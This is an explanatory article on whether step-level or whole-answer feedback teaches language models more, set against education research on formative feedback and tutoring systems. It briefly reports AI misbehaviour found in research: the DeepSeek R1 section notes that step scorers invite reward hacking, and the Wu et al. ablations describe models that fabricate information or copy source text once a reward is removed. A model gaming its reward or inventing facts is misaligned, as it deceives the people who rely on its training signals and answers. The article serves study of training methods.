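# Fine-grained and holistic human feedback for language models, in light of research on formative feedback

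## Feedback to students and feedback to language models

Feedback is information about a performance that goes back to whoever or whatever produced it. A teacher's note in the margin of an essay is feedback, and so is a rating of a language model's answer that developers use to adjust the model. Language models are programs that write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Much of their training with feedback relies on holistic judgement, in which a person or another model compares whole answers, or a program checks the final result. Local critique judges an identified part of the answer, such as a false sentence or a wrong step in a calculation. It costs more to collect, and developers want to know whether it teaches a model anything that holistic judgement does not.

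Education researchers have varied feedback to human learners in similar ways for decades. *Focus on Formative Feedback* (Shute, 2007), a review for the American testing organisation ETS, found hundreds of studies from the previous fifty years but "no consistent pattern of results". The opinion piece *Let Me Teach You* (Borges, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) draws on that literature because designers of written feedback for language models had mostly relied on intuition. Applying the literature to language models takes some care because the two fields use the same words for different things.

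### A solution that goes wrong at step 3

A shop buys 8 boxes of 30 pencils. A quarter of the pencils turn out to be broken. The shop sells the rest in packs of 6, at 2 dollars a pack. How much money does it take? A student, or a model, writes:

1. 8 × 30 = 240, so the shop has 240 pencils.
2. A quarter of 240 is 60, so 60 pencils are broken.
3. The shop therefore sells 60 pencils.
4. 60 ÷ 6 = 10, so it sells 10 packs.
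5. 10 × 2 = 20, so it takes 20 dollars.

The right answer is 60 dollars, because the shop sells the other 180 pencils in 30 packs. Steps 4 and 5 apply the right operations to a wrong number from an earlier step.

A judge could respond to this solution in several ways:

- with a preference, by reading it beside another solution and picking the other one;
- with "wrong" on the whole;
- with a mark on each step: right, right, wrong, right, right;
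- with a sentence: "Sixty is the number of broken pencils; the shop sells the ones that are left."

The preference carries the least information about the mistake. The preferred solution may also be wrong, and the judge may have chosen it for its layout. Borges and colleagues point out that ranking one answer above another reveals little about the quality of either or how to improve them. "Wrong" at least rules out 20 dollars as the answer, but the error could be in any of the five steps.

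The marks on the steps locate the error only by convention, since a strict marker could also fail steps 4 and 5, whose numbers are false. The mark on step 3 also doesn't show why that step is wrong. The writer may have misread "the rest" or copied the wrong number from the line above, and the reader can tell which only from the sentence.

### Levels, and four other things that vary

Shute defines formative feedback as information given to a learner to change their thinking or behaviour and so improve their learning. Unlike a final grade, which records a performance, formative feedback comes during learning and is meant to help with the next attempt.

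The most widely used scheme for sorting feedback, from Hattie and Timperley's *The Power of Feedback* (2007), distinguishes four levels by what the feedback is about. Task feedback is about the work itself ("The shop doesn't sell 60 pencils"). Process feedback is about how to do such work ("When a problem removes part of a quantity, write down what each number counts"). Self-regulation feedback is about how learners monitor themselves ("Before you go on, check that you have the number the question asks about"). Self feedback is about the person ("You're good at maths"). Hattie and Timperley argue that comments on the person work worst. They rate process and self-regulation feedback as powerful for deep understanding, and complain that task feedback often fails to generalise to other tasks.

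Level is only one of the properties in which two pieces of feedback can differ. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, surveyed 141 papers on human feedback to artificial agents and needed nine dimensions to classify them. Five properties matter most for comparing students with models:

| Property | What varies | On the pencil problem |
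|---|---|---|
| Grain | the size of the unit that one piece of feedback covers | a mark on step 3, or one mark on all five steps |
| Level | what the feedback is about | the number 60, the way of reading "the rest", or the habit of checking |
| Specificity | how much detail it gives | "wrong", or the sentence about the broken pencils |
| Timing | how soon it comes | before step 4, at the end of the solution, or next week |
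| Frequency | how often it comes | on every problem, or on one in five |

Any of these can change while the others stay the same. Marks on each step are fine-grained but contain almost no detail, while a paragraph on the whole solution that explains the misreading is coarse-grained but detailed. Shute's list of the qualities that researchers recommend includes both "specific" and "infrequent", which makes sense only if detail and frequency are separate. But experiments do not always separate them. A study that replaces one mark per solution with five changes the grain and also increases the number of judgements, so an improvement could come from either.

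Grain and level are the easiest to confuse, because machine learning researchers call a score for each step a "process reward". In Hattie and Timperley's scheme, "step 3 is wrong" is fine-grained feedback about the task, not the process, because it contains nothing about how to read a problem of this kind. Evidence that process-level comments help students is therefore not by itself evidence that step scores help models.

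Education researchers distinguish types of feedback by how specific they are. Verdict feedback, which they call knowledge of results or verification, consists only of "right" or "wrong". Correct-answer feedback gives the answer, "60 dollars", without comment. Elaborated feedback explains the error or shows how to correct it. Shute's list of types also includes error-flagging, which marks where the mistakes are without giving the right answer. Of these types, error-flagging is the closest to the step marks that developers collect for models.

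"Corrective feedback" means different things in different papers. Hattie and Timperley use it for knowledge of results. In a later meta-analysis that Hattie co-authored, it typically includes the correct answer. Metz and colleagues use it for showing an agent what it should have done instead.

### Reading an effect size

Studies of students use different tests, so researchers convert their results to a common unit, the effect size:

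d = (average of the feedback group − average of the comparison group) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

Suppose a class without feedback averages 60 points on a test, with a standard deviation of 10. An effect of d = 0.5 means that a comparable class with feedback averages 65. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 69% of the students with feedback score above 60, the average of the other class, compared with 50% if feedback had no effect. Some studies report g, which is d with a small correction for small samples.

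A meta-analysis combines the effect sizes of many studies into a weighted average. *The Power of Feedback Revisited* (Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie, 2020) combined 994 effects from 435 studies of feedback in education and found an average effect of 0.55. Excluding 35 extreme values lowered the average to 0.48. Some of the largest came from an earlier meta-analysis of music as a reward. It reported an effect of 11.98 for a single study, and Wisniewski and colleagues could not determine how that value had been calculated.

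The remaining results still varied widely. The usual measure of this heterogeneity, I², estimates how much of the variation reflects real differences between studies rather than sampling error, and it was 83%. Of the full set of effects, 17% were negative, meaning that the students with feedback did worse. The average of 0.48 is therefore the middle of a broad spread and does not predict the effect of any particular kind of feedback. It also depends on the mix of studies. Those with a control group averaged 0.42, and those that only tested the same students before and after averaged 0.63.

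Publication bias distorts the average in a more predictable direction, because a study that finds nothing is less likely to reach a journal. Journal articles in this collection averaged 0.49, compared with 0.36 for dissertations, which students have to finish whatever they find. If researchers published everything, the results of small studies would scatter widely but evenly around the average. The journal results leaned to one side, which also suggests publication bias. The dissertations showed no detectable lean, but they included only 116 effects, compared with 843 from journals, and a lean is harder to detect in a smaller set.

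Small gaps between published averages therefore deserve little weight. For example, Hattie and Timperley cite a 1996 meta-analysis by the psychologists Kluger and DeNisi, in which the average effect was 0.32 where learners received a lot of feedback and 0.39 where they received little. That gap is about half as large as the one between journals and dissertations.

### How a judgement changes a model

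A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection, and then to imitate good answers to questions. It then usually receives feedback on its own answers. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Lambert (2025) describes in detail in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

It begins with preference pairs. A judge reads two answers to the same prompt and chooses one. The judge was originally a person, but in most of the popular public datasets for preference training it is now another language model. Developers then fit a reward model to these choices. This is typically a language model that they have altered to output a single number, the score r, for a whole answer. The Bradley-Terry formula connects the scores to the choices:

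P(judge prefers A to B) = e^r(A) ÷ (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The formula gives 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when A's score is one point higher, and 88% when it is two points higher. The result depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to both does not change it, and a high score alone does not mean that an answer is correct.

Fitting the reward model means making the judge's choices as probable as possible, by minimising −log P for the answer the judge chose. Say the judge prefers a correct pencil solution to the one above, but the reward model gives the correct one 1 point and the wrong one 2. The formula then gives the judge's choice a probability of only 27%, and the loss is 1.31. Once further fitting puts the correct solution two points ahead, the loss falls to 0.13. Nobody has pointed out the misreading in step 3. If the reward model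 learns to penalise this kind of misreading, it does so because the misreading separates chosen from rejected answers in many pairs.

Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model itself, which the literature calls the policy. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm changes the policy's parameters for every token according to the rule

change in parameters ∝ A × ∇ log p(token | text so far)

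The term ∇ log p is the direction to move the parameters to make that token more probable at that position. A is the advantage, which measures how much better the answer scored than expected. A positive advantage raises the token's probability and a negative one lowers it. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

Simple versions of the algorithm use one advantage for all the tokens of an answer, so within a single answer, the mistake in step 3 of the pencil solution also lowers the advantage for steps 1 and 2. But the policy normally writes several answers to each problem. Suppose it writes four, all with the same first two steps, word for word. Two reach 60 dollars and receive a reward of 1, while the other two repeat the mistake and receive 0.

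One common method subtracts the average of the other three rewards from each reward, which gives the correct solutions an advantage of 1 − 1/3 = 2/3 and the wrong ones 0 − 2/3 = −2/3. The four adjustments cancel exactly on steps 1 and 2. From step 3 onwards, the correct text becomes more probable and the wrong text less probable.

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which parts of an answer caused its success or failure. The example shows that a single score per answer can solve it, given enough answers to compare. Real answers differ in wording from the start, so the cancellation is only approximate and takes many more samples. If all four solutions are wrong, each reward equals the average of the others, so the advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the problem. Marks on the steps would still distinguish the good beginnings from the bad step. Some algorithms, such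 as proximal policy optimization, train an additional model to estimate the expected reward at each token, so they can give different tokens different credit even when the only reward comes at the end.

Direct preference optimization trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the starting model as the reference. It still works on whole answers, because it sums the log-probabilities of all the tokens in each.

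For problems with a definite answer, developers can replace preferences with an outcome reward, a single score for the final result. A program may assign this score by comparing 20 with 60. An outcome reward model learns to predict this score. In the usual training, according to Lambert, developers copy the label "incorrect" onto every token of the pencil solution, including those in the two correct steps.

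A process reward is a score for each step. A process reward model learns to assign these scores from labels at the end of each step, typically 1 for correct, 0 for neutral and −1 for incorrect, and it judges each step given the problem and the previous steps. A step can be labeled correct even if the solution is no longer on course, which is how steps 4 and 5 can earn a 1.

A developer can also label steps without a human marker. The developer has a model finish the solution many times from the end of step 2, counts how often it reaches the correct answer of 60 dollars, and then does the same from the end of step 3. A sharp drop indicates that the mistake is in step 3. The resulting labels cover individual steps but are based entirely on final answers. They can differ from a human marker's labels, since steps 4 and 5 will also score badly if the model seldom recovers from the mistake.

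Either kind of reward model can train a policy, or it can select the best of several finished answers without changing the policy. To rank whole solutions, a process reward model has to combine its step scores into one number. If it gives the five steps of the pencil solution 0.98, 0.97, 0.05, 0.90 and 0.90, the average is still fairly high at 0.76, but the minimum is 0.05, so the choice of rule can determine whether that solution is selected.

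None of these formulas has a place for the sentence about the broken pencils. Metz and colleagues describe learning from feedback as a translation, in which an algorithm converts whatever the person expressed into a target and a number. Their example of a simple translation for comments in ordinary language is a classifier that outputs 1 for a positive comment, 0 for a neutral one and −1 for a negative one. The explanation of step 3 would become −1, and if only that score reaches the update rule, it changes the parameters exactly as a −1 from a ticked box would. Developers who want to keep the comment's content need another method, such as placing the comment in the model's input and having it revise the answer, or training the model to imitate the revised version.

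## The case that local feedback teaches more

Even without an explanation, a mark on step 3 of the pencil solution shows where the error is. A student can reread one line instead of five, and a training algorithm can make that line less probable and leave steps 1 and 2 alone.

People who favour local feedback can accept that holistic judgement works, but they argue that it wastes practice. A learner given only a verdict on the whole answer uses many attempts to find the fault, and needs more when the answer is longer.

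### How often a correct step fails

Suppose a model gets each step right 90% of the time, the steps are independent, and a single wrong step spoils the answer. If one step of a five-step answer is right, the other four are all right 66% of the time (0.9⁴). In the remaining 34% of cases, the correct step is part of a failed answer and gets the same score as the mistake. In a twenty-step answer, this happens to a correct step 86% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁹).

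Under the same assumptions, a failed twenty-step answer contains about 18 correct steps on average. An update that makes the whole answer less probable also makes those correct steps less probable.

Even so, the average signal points in the right direction. A wrong step never appears in a successful answer, so its average score is 0. A correct step averages 0.66 in five-step answers and 0.14 in twenty-step answers. Mistakes elsewhere in the answer are equally likely whether step 1 is right or wrong, so they add noise to the comparison but can't reverse it. Subtracting the average score of all answers gives the advantages that the training algorithm uses:

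| | Five steps | Twenty steps |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that succeed | 59% | 12% |
| Correct steps that sit in a failed answer | 34% | 86% |
| Average advantage of a correct step | +0.07 | +0.01 |
| Average advantage of a wrong step | −0.59 | −0.12 |
| Tries of a correct step for a 99% chance of at least one success | 5 | 32 |

The last row shows the effect of the noise. If a model uses the correct version of a step in ten different twenty-step answers, there is a 23% chance that all ten fail. The outcome scores then don't distinguish that version from the wrong one. Reducing this risk below 1% takes 32 answers, whereas a reliable marker can tell the two versions apart after reading one of each. Some theorists who compare outcome and process supervision argue that the real disadvantage of outcome scores is much smaller than such examples suggest.

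Outcome scores favour correct steps on average in the example only because it treats the steps as independent, which real steps aren't. A correct but difficult opening may lead a weak model into algebra that it usually gets wrong, while a wrong shortcut sometimes reaches the right number by luck. Outcome scores could then favour the shortcut on average, and more samples would only strengthen that preference. A marker who reads the steps could see that the shortcut is wrong, so local feedback may have an advantage that more outcome-scored samples can't replace.

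### Tutoring programs that check each step

Tutoring software allows a rough test of the argument on students, because some programs give finer-grained feedback than others. With an answer-based program, the student solves the problem on paper, types in the result and learns whether it is right. A step-based program checks each step as the student enters it. For example, Andes, a physics tutor, responds to each axis, vector and equation. A substep-based program also discusses the reasoning behind a step with the student, and a human tutor can interrupt at any point.

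In a 2011 talk on intelligent tutoring systems (ITS), *Now that ITS are as effective as human tutors*, the computer scientist Kurt VanLehn gave a reason to expect students to learn more from feedback on smaller units of work. A student who hears "wrong" after a long chain of inferences has to search the whole chain for the mistake, but a short chain is easy to search. Similarly, one hint may be enough for a student to reach the next step but not the final answer.

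In the same year, VanLehn published a review of the experiments, *The Relative Effectiveness of Human Tutoring, Intelligent Tutoring Systems, and Other Tutoring Systems*. The common belief was that answer-based programs raised scores by 0.3 standard deviations, intelligent tutoring systems by 1.0 and human tutors by 2.0. VanLehn compared every pair of methods for which there were experiments, including "no tutoring", which means instruction in the same content without a tutor.

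| Comparison | Number of effects | Mean effect size | Statistically reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-based and no tutoring | 165 | 0.31 | 40% |
| Step-based and no tutoring | 28 | 0.76 | 68% |
| Substep-based and no tutoring | 26 | 0.40 | 54% |
| Human and no tutoring | 10 | 0.79 | 80% |
| Step-based and answer-based | 2 | 0.40 | 50% |
| Substep-based and answer-based | 6 | 0.32 | 33% |
| Human and answer-based | 1 | −0.04 | 0% |
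| Substep-based and step-based | 11 | 0.16 | 0% |
| Human and step-based | 10 | 0.21 | 30% |
| Human and substep-based | 5 | −0.12 | 0% |

Step-based programs did about as well as human tutors and much better than answer-based programs. The gains levelled off below the step, and none of the eleven direct comparisons between substep-based and step-based programs found a reliable difference. VanLehn called this levelling off the interaction plateau.

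Differences between the first four rows can mislead, because the rows compare each method with no tutoring in different experiments, with different students and tests. In those rows, substep-based tutoring looks 0.36 worse than step-based tutoring, but in direct comparisons it was 0.16 better. The 0.45 gap between answer-based tutoring (0.31) and step-based tutoring (0.76) could mislead in the same way. The direct comparison of these two methods matters most for local feedback. It gave a similar average difference of 0.40, but from only two effects, which are very little evidence for the central claim.

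There is more evidence for the plateau, though much of it comes from small experiments. When Andes detects a conceptual error, it shows the student a paragraph of about 300 words. An extended version, Andes-Atlas, covers the same content in a dialogue. The dialogue did better in the first experiment, but the researchers had not properly matched the content of the two versions. In three later experiments, with 26, 21 and 12 students, it did no better than the paragraph, though these were too small to detect a modest benefit.

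A larger series of seven experiments, Why2, compared human tutors, two dialogue programs and a program that showed a written explanation whenever a step in the student's essay was wrong or missing. The tutors and programs all taught about equally well, except that human tutors beat the written explanations when students who had not yet taken physics used material written for students who had.

If learning gains level off once feedback covers each step, that is consistent with the argument about wasted practice. When students can find the fault within a step unaided, finer feedback saves them no further searching. In the chapter *What Do Human Tutors Do?*, VanLehn reports that human tutors are good at noticing errors but rarely work out the misconceptions behind them. In one study, telling tutors about their students' misconceptions did not make the tutoring more effective. But tutors usually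 reteach the correct step, and step-based programs offer hints as well as marks, so the effect of 0.76 is not due to the marks alone.

A study of chemistry students who used a tutoring program, *Does Student Learning Rate Depend on Feedback Type and Prior Knowledge?* (2025), estimated the contribution of each kind of feedback separately. Feedback on correctness was associated with faster learning at all levels of prior knowledge, while next-step help, which the program gave before students made a mistake, was associated with slower learning. This supports the idea that much of the benefit of feedback comes from locating the error, although the two kinds of feedback differed in timing as well as content.

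### What later reviews of tutoring found

Later reviews confirm that intelligent tutoring systems help, but their estimates of how much vary widely. The most favourable, Kulik and Fletcher's *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2016), found a median effect of 0.66 across 50 evaluations. It also found that average effects levelled off between step-based programs (0.60) and substep-based ones (0.63). Other meta-analyses it summarises found averages of 0.43 across all settings, 0.35 in colleges and only 0.05 in school mathematics. *Do intelligent tutoring systems benefit K-12 students?* (2025), by Leite, Zhang and colleagues, combined 77 effects from 18 studies in American schools and found an average of 0.27.

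Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the tests. In Kulik and Fletcher's collection, the average effect was 0.73 on tests written for the study and 0.13 on standardised tests. The difference also appears within single studies. An early algebra tutor raised scores by 0.99 on problems like the ones it taught and by 0.36 on standardised questions. Students who receive feedback on every step clearly get better at the kind of problem they practise, but the evidence that they get better at other kinds is much weaker.

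The measured advantage of tutoring also depends on the comparison group. Kulik and Fletcher separately examined six reports in which the comparison students read explanations taken from the tutoring program or watched recordings of other students using it. In these reports, the program's average advantage fell to 0.18. The comparison students received much of the content without feedback on their own steps and learned nearly as much, which suggests that the benefit of tutoring doesn't come entirely from showing students where they went wrong.

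These reviews add little to the comparison between step-level and answer-level feedback. Kulik and Fletcher excluded experiments in which the control group used an answer-based program. Létourneau, Deslandes Martineau and Charland (2025) included comparisons with simpler software in *A systematic review of AI-driven intelligent tutoring systems (ITS) in K-12 education*, which covers 28 studies with 4,597 students. They found that intelligent systems generally helped, but the benefit was smaller when the comparison group used a non-intelligent tutoring program. Step-level feedback probably teaches students more than answer-level feedback, but by less than the gap between 0.31 and 0.76 suggests.

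### Rewards for sentences

The best-known local feedback for language models is a mark on each step of a mathematical solution, as in OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step*. Prose has no numbered steps, and it can have several kinds of fault. In 2023, *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, by Wu, Hu and colleagues, proposed a way to train on such faults, called Fine-Grained RLHF. The paper used GPT-2 large and T5-large, both tiny by current standards, but its design is still one of the cleanest tests of where in a text to place a reward.

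In ordinary training with a holistic reward, the last token of the answer receives the whole score. Wu and colleagues instead divided the answer into segments and gave a reward at the end of each one, with a separate reward model for each type of error. The reward for token t is

r_t = Σ_k Σ_j 1(t ends segment j of type k) × w_k × R_k(segment j) − β × log(p(token t) ÷ p_start(token t))

Here k indexes the error types and j indexes the segments. The factor 1(…) equals 1 if the token is the last in its segment and 0 otherwise, so most tokens receive nothing from the first term. R_k is the score from the reward model for error type k, and w_k is the weight developers give that type. The second term is the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, and β sets its strength. A holistic reward is the special case with one reward model and one segment, the whole answer.

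For questions that need a long answer, Wu and colleagues defined three error types, each with its own grain:

- irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text, for each part of a sentence between commas or semicolons;
- false or unverifiable facts, for each sentence;
- missing information, for the whole answer.

One of their examples is the question of whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. The model answers in two sentences, first that it takes longer, then that the reason is water's lower boiling point there. The first sentence is relevant but false, so it receives +0.3 and −0.5. The second is relevant and true, so it receives +0.3 and +0.5, and the answer receives another +0.3 at the end for being complete. A preference model in the same illustration gives the answer a single score of −0.35, which doesn't separate the false sentence from the true one.

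#### The toxicity experiment

Wu and colleagues first tested the method on toxic language. They gave GPT-2 sentence openings from the web that tend to elicit toxic continuations, and trained it to continue them harmlessly. A classifier trained on human ratings supplied both the holistic and the sentence-level feedback by scoring text from 0 (harmless) to 1 (toxic). The holistic reward was 1 minus the score of the finished text. The reward for each sentence was how much it lowered the score of the text so far.

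The two rewards add up to the same thing, apart from a constant. Let s₀ be the toxicity score before the model has written anything, and s₁, s₂ and s₃ the scores after one, two and three sentences. The sentence rewards sum to

(s₀ − s₁) + (s₁ − s₂) + (s₂ − s₃) = s₀ − s₃

The holistic reward is 1 − s₃. It exceeds the sum of the sentence rewards by 1 − s₀, which does not depend on what the model writes. Suppose the score starts at 0 and goes to 0.05, 0.60 and 0.55. The sentence rewards are −0.05, −0.55 and +0.05, for a total of −0.55, and the holistic reward is 0.45, which is higher by exactly 1. Both conditions use the same classifier, and because the difference is constant, they rank finished texts identically. But only the sentence rewards put the penalty of 0.55 on the second sentence, where the toxic language is.

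Wu and colleagues scored each opening by the most toxic of four continuations and averaged the scores over all openings. The untrained model scored 0.192, the model trained with the holistic reward 0.130, and the model trained with sentence rewards 0.081. Toxicity also fell faster during training with sentence rewards. The gap is large considering that the texts were at most 48 tokens long, so there were few sentences to tell apart. The holistic condition also got some help with credit assignment from the token-by-token estimates of the training algorithm, proximal policy optimization.

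The comparison is flawed because the two conditions used different drift penalties. Wu and colleagues chose the training settings separately for each condition, aiming for similar fluency, and ended up with a penalty β of 0.3 for the holistic reward and 0.1 for the sentence rewards. Their search showed that a stronger penalty leaves more toxicity, so the weaker penalty may account for part of the gap in toxicity. But the model with sentence rewards also wrote more fluently. Its perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under a larger language model, was 9.77, compared with 11.75 for the holistic condition. It may have stayed fluent under a weaker penalty because its rewards were better placed, but only a run with equal penalties could settle that. The same classifier also gave the rewards and measured the results, so the experiment shows better learning of the classifier's score,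 not necessarily texts that people would find less toxic.

#### The question-answering experiment

In the second experiment, the feedback came from people. Workers marked errors in answers that T5 had generated from Wikipedia passages, and the same workers compared pairs of answers for the holistic condition. Wu and colleagues trained reward models on each kind of feedback and used them to train the language model.

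The local rewards did better, most clearly on facts. The factual reward model rated 74.9% of sentences free of factual errors before training with feedback, 78.1% after training on preferences and 81.6% after training on local feedback. People who marked errors in 200 test answers also found fewer factual errors after local feedback. Relevance got worse after training on preferences but stayed level after training on local feedback.

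When people compared whole answers, they preferred the model with local feedback in 30.5% of cases and the preference-trained model in 24.5%, and called the rest a tie. With 200 answers, that is 61 against 49, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven more than a quarter of the time. Local feedback reduced the errors it targeted, but it did not clearly produce answers that people liked better overall.

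The second experiment also changed more than the placement of the reward. The local condition had three reward models instead of one, different instructions for the workers and a different kind of judgement. The holistic reward model was also poor, predicting which of two answers people preferred only 57.2% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The completeness model, which also scored whole answers but only for missing information, was right 70.9% of the time. Some of the advantage may therefore come from asking a narrower question, regardless of how much text each judgement covers.

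Scoring each type of error separately also gives developers choices that a single score hides. When Wu and colleagues removed the relevance reward, the average answer grew from 102 to 179 tokens because the model copied long stretches of the source passages. When they removed the factual reward instead, the model answered more directly but made up more information.

Two workers marked the same 300 answers. They agreed on whether a part of a sentence was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent in 83% of cases, on whether a sentence contained a factual error in 92%, and on whether an answer was complete in 85%. These percentages include agreement by chance. The workers seldom agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, so Wu and colleagues trained the reward models on fixed units instead of the exact text the workers had marked. For each question, marking one answer took about six minutes,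 the same as comparing four answers in all six possible pairs.

### Marking what people like and dislike

In December 2025, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues tried local feedback without reward models in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*. Their annotators read pairs of long answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They highlighted passages they liked or disliked, ticked reasons such as "It's too wordy", and chose the better answer. The model then rewrote its own answer in steps, each dealing with one disliked passage. This produced 1,303 edits from 277 answers.

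Each edit gives a preference pair, with the version after the edit as the chosen answer and the version before it as the rejected one. The label still covers two whole answers, but they differ in only one place, so the pair gives local feedback in a holistic format. The text leading up to the edit is identical in both answers, so it cancels, as the shared steps of the pencil solutions did. Training on such similar pairs with direct preference optimization sometimes collapsed, so CH-Wang and colleagues used a related method designed for pairs like these.

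Four people then compared answers from the trained models on 40 new prompts. The scores are Elo ratings. On the usual scale, a model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of their comparisons.

| Training data | Number of pairs | Elo from human judges |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 1383 |
| Ordinary preference pairs | 277 | 1465 |
| Original answer and its first edit | 277 | 1525 |
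| Original answer and its full rewrite | 277 | 1612 |
| Single edits, reduced to the same number | 277 | 1620 |
| All single edits | 1,303 | 1634 |

In human ratings, the model trained on all single edits leads the one trained on ordinary preference pairs by 169 points, which corresponds to winning about 73% of comparisons. With only 263 comparisons, the 95% interval is wide, from 4 to 247 points, and barely excludes zero. An automatic judge making 2,898 comparisons on 138 prompts put the lead at 253 points, with a much narrower interval.

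Annotators took 455 seconds per pair of answers to give highlights, reasons and a preference, compared with 419 seconds to give the preference alone. The difference is small because most of the time goes into reading two long answers, which both tasks require.

Agreement between annotators was less encouraging. It was 0.47 for the preferences, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and negligible for the exact passages and reasons. CH-Wang and colleagues point out that annotators didn't have to mark every fault, so two people who highlighted different passages may not have disagreed. That is plausible, but the researchers didn't ask annotators whether they accepted each other's marks. The workers in the earlier question-answering experiment had definitions of each error type and fixed units to judge, which may be why they agreed more.

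The rating of 1612 for full rewrites complicates the case for local training signals. A full rewrite changes all the disliked passages at once, so the training pair doesn't isolate any single fault. Full rewrites still performed almost as well as single edits. The difference of 22 points is well within the margin of error, and it shrinks to 8 points when the number of pairs is equal. Much of the gain over ordinary preference pairs may therefore come from guided revision, which produces a better answer than the ones the model first wrote, while ordinary pairs can only favour the better of two existing answers.

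The starting points also differed. CH-Wang and colleagues trained the model to imitate the full rewrites before training it on the edit-based pairs, but skipped that stage when training on ordinary preference pairs. Imitation alone brought no improvement, with a rating of 1377, though it may have prepared the model for the training that followed.

People's local comments clearly shaped the rewrites. But CH-Wang and colleagues did not test a model that revised its answers without comments, or with one general comment on the whole answer, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the highlights and how much from a second attempt.

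## The case that judging the whole answer is enough

The argument for local feedback is that learners waste practice without it, but this matters less for a language model because it can practice so quickly. It can write hundreds of solutions to the pencil problem while a person marks a few, and a program can check every final result. A mistake that matters makes the answers containing it fail more often, so with enough answers the difference shows up in the scores, even though nobody has pointed to the mistake.

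Judgements of whole answers can also be more reliable. Comparing 20 dollars with 60 takes no interpretation, whereas a marker has to decide whether steps 4 and 5 count as right. People who hold this view argue that if the judgement is accurate and at least some answers succeed, repetition teaches the parts as well.

### How a group of answers assigns credit

The method that best fits this view is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. It works like the method in the earlier four-answer example, except that it subtracts the average of the whole group, including the answer itself. On the pencil problem, it could go like this:

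1. The model writes eight solutions, all with the same two correct steps at the start. Five continue with "the shop sells 60 pencils" and three with "the shop sells 180 pencils". One of those three then gets the division wrong.
2. A program compares each final result with 60 dollars. Two solutions receive 1 and six receive 0.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average, 0.25, from each score. The two successful solutions now have an advantage of +0.75 and the six failures −0.25.
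4. Every token in a solution receives that solution's advantage.

Adding up the advantages for each piece of text shows where the pressure falls:

| Text | Solutions that contain it | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Steps 1 and 2 | 8 | 0 |
| "sells 60 pencils" | 5 | −1.25 |
| "sells 180 pencils" | 3 | +1.25 |
| 180 ÷ 6, done correctly | 2 | +1.50 |
| 180 ÷ 6, done wrongly | 1 | −0.25 |

One correct "180" appears in a failed solution and loses 0.25 because of a mistake elsewhere in that solution, but the two successes outweigh this loss. The original version of the method also divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, here 0.43, which changes the advantages to +1.73 and −0.58 but doesn't change their signs.

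DeepSeek trained its R1 model this way, rewarding correct final answers, and the model learned to write long chains of reasoning. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment in language models, reports that R1 averages about 23,000 tokens per answer on problems from AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition. According to Zhang, giving every token the same advantage is a crude approximation, but it works for shorter texts.

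The R1 paper of January 2025 lists process reward models among the team's unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons. First, steps are hard to define outside neat calculations. Second, checking whether a step is correct is difficult, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Third, a trained step scorer invites reward hacking, and retraining it complicates the rest of the training process. The team accepted that such models can rank finished answers or guide a search, but found the benefit in large-scale training too small to justify the extra computation. These objections concern label quality and the practical difficulty of using a step scorer, and they don't imply that accurate feedback on individual steps would have taught the model nothing.

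Groups in which every answer fails still produce no update. If a model solves a problem only 1% of the time, this happens in 92% of its groups of eight answers.

### A theorem about totals and parts

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) argue in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that developers may be using outcome scores badly, rather than the scores being inferior in principle. They support this with a theorem about learning from a fixed collection of answers.

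Each answer has H steps. At step h the model is in a situation s_h and takes an action a_h, which earns a reward r(s_h, a_h). Process data contain all H rewards, and outcome data only their total, R. To recover the missing rewards, Jia and colleagues choose, from a set of candidate reward functions, the one whose step rewards add up most nearly to the observed totals:

r̂ = the r that minimises Σ (r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(s_H, a_H) − R)²

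They then fill in the step rewards with r̂ and train as if someone had supplied them. The theorem bounds the resulting error. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every policy π,

|J_r̂(π) − J(π)| ≲ H^(3/2) × √(C(π) × log(K ÷ δ) ÷ N)

J(π) is the true average total reward that π earns, and J_r̂(π) is the estimate based on r̂. N is the number of answers, K is the number of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one, and ≲ leaves out a constant. The coverage C(π) is the largest ratio, over all steps, situations and actions, of how often π takes an action in a situation to how often the policy that generated the data did.

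N, the number of answers needed to guarantee a given accuracy, grows with H³, where H is the horizon, or number of steps. If coverage stays the same, the guarantee for twenty steps takes 64 times as many answers as the one for five. The phrase "up to polynomial factors in horizon" refers to this kind of growth. Seeing only totals may multiply the number of answers needed by a factor like 20³, which is 8,000, but not by one like 2²⁰, which is over a million. The actual increase may be far smaller, because the theorem gives only an upper limit.

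Totals can be enough to compare policies, which is surprising because errors in the parts could cancel. The estimate r̂ might overrate an answer's opening and underrate its ending by the same amount. But suppose two openings lead to the same situation, so the same endings can follow both. If r̂ overrates only one of the openings, no correction to the endings can make both totals right. With enough such overlaps, matching the totals makes the estimates of the parts accurate enough for the comparison.

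#### The coverage assumption

Earlier analyses measured coverage over whole answers. The theorem is stronger because it measures coverage at each step. Suppose a new policy makes one particular choice twice as often as the old one at each of twenty steps. An answer with all twenty choices becomes 2²⁰ times as frequent, but the ratio at each step is only 2, provided that earlier choices don't change the later situations.

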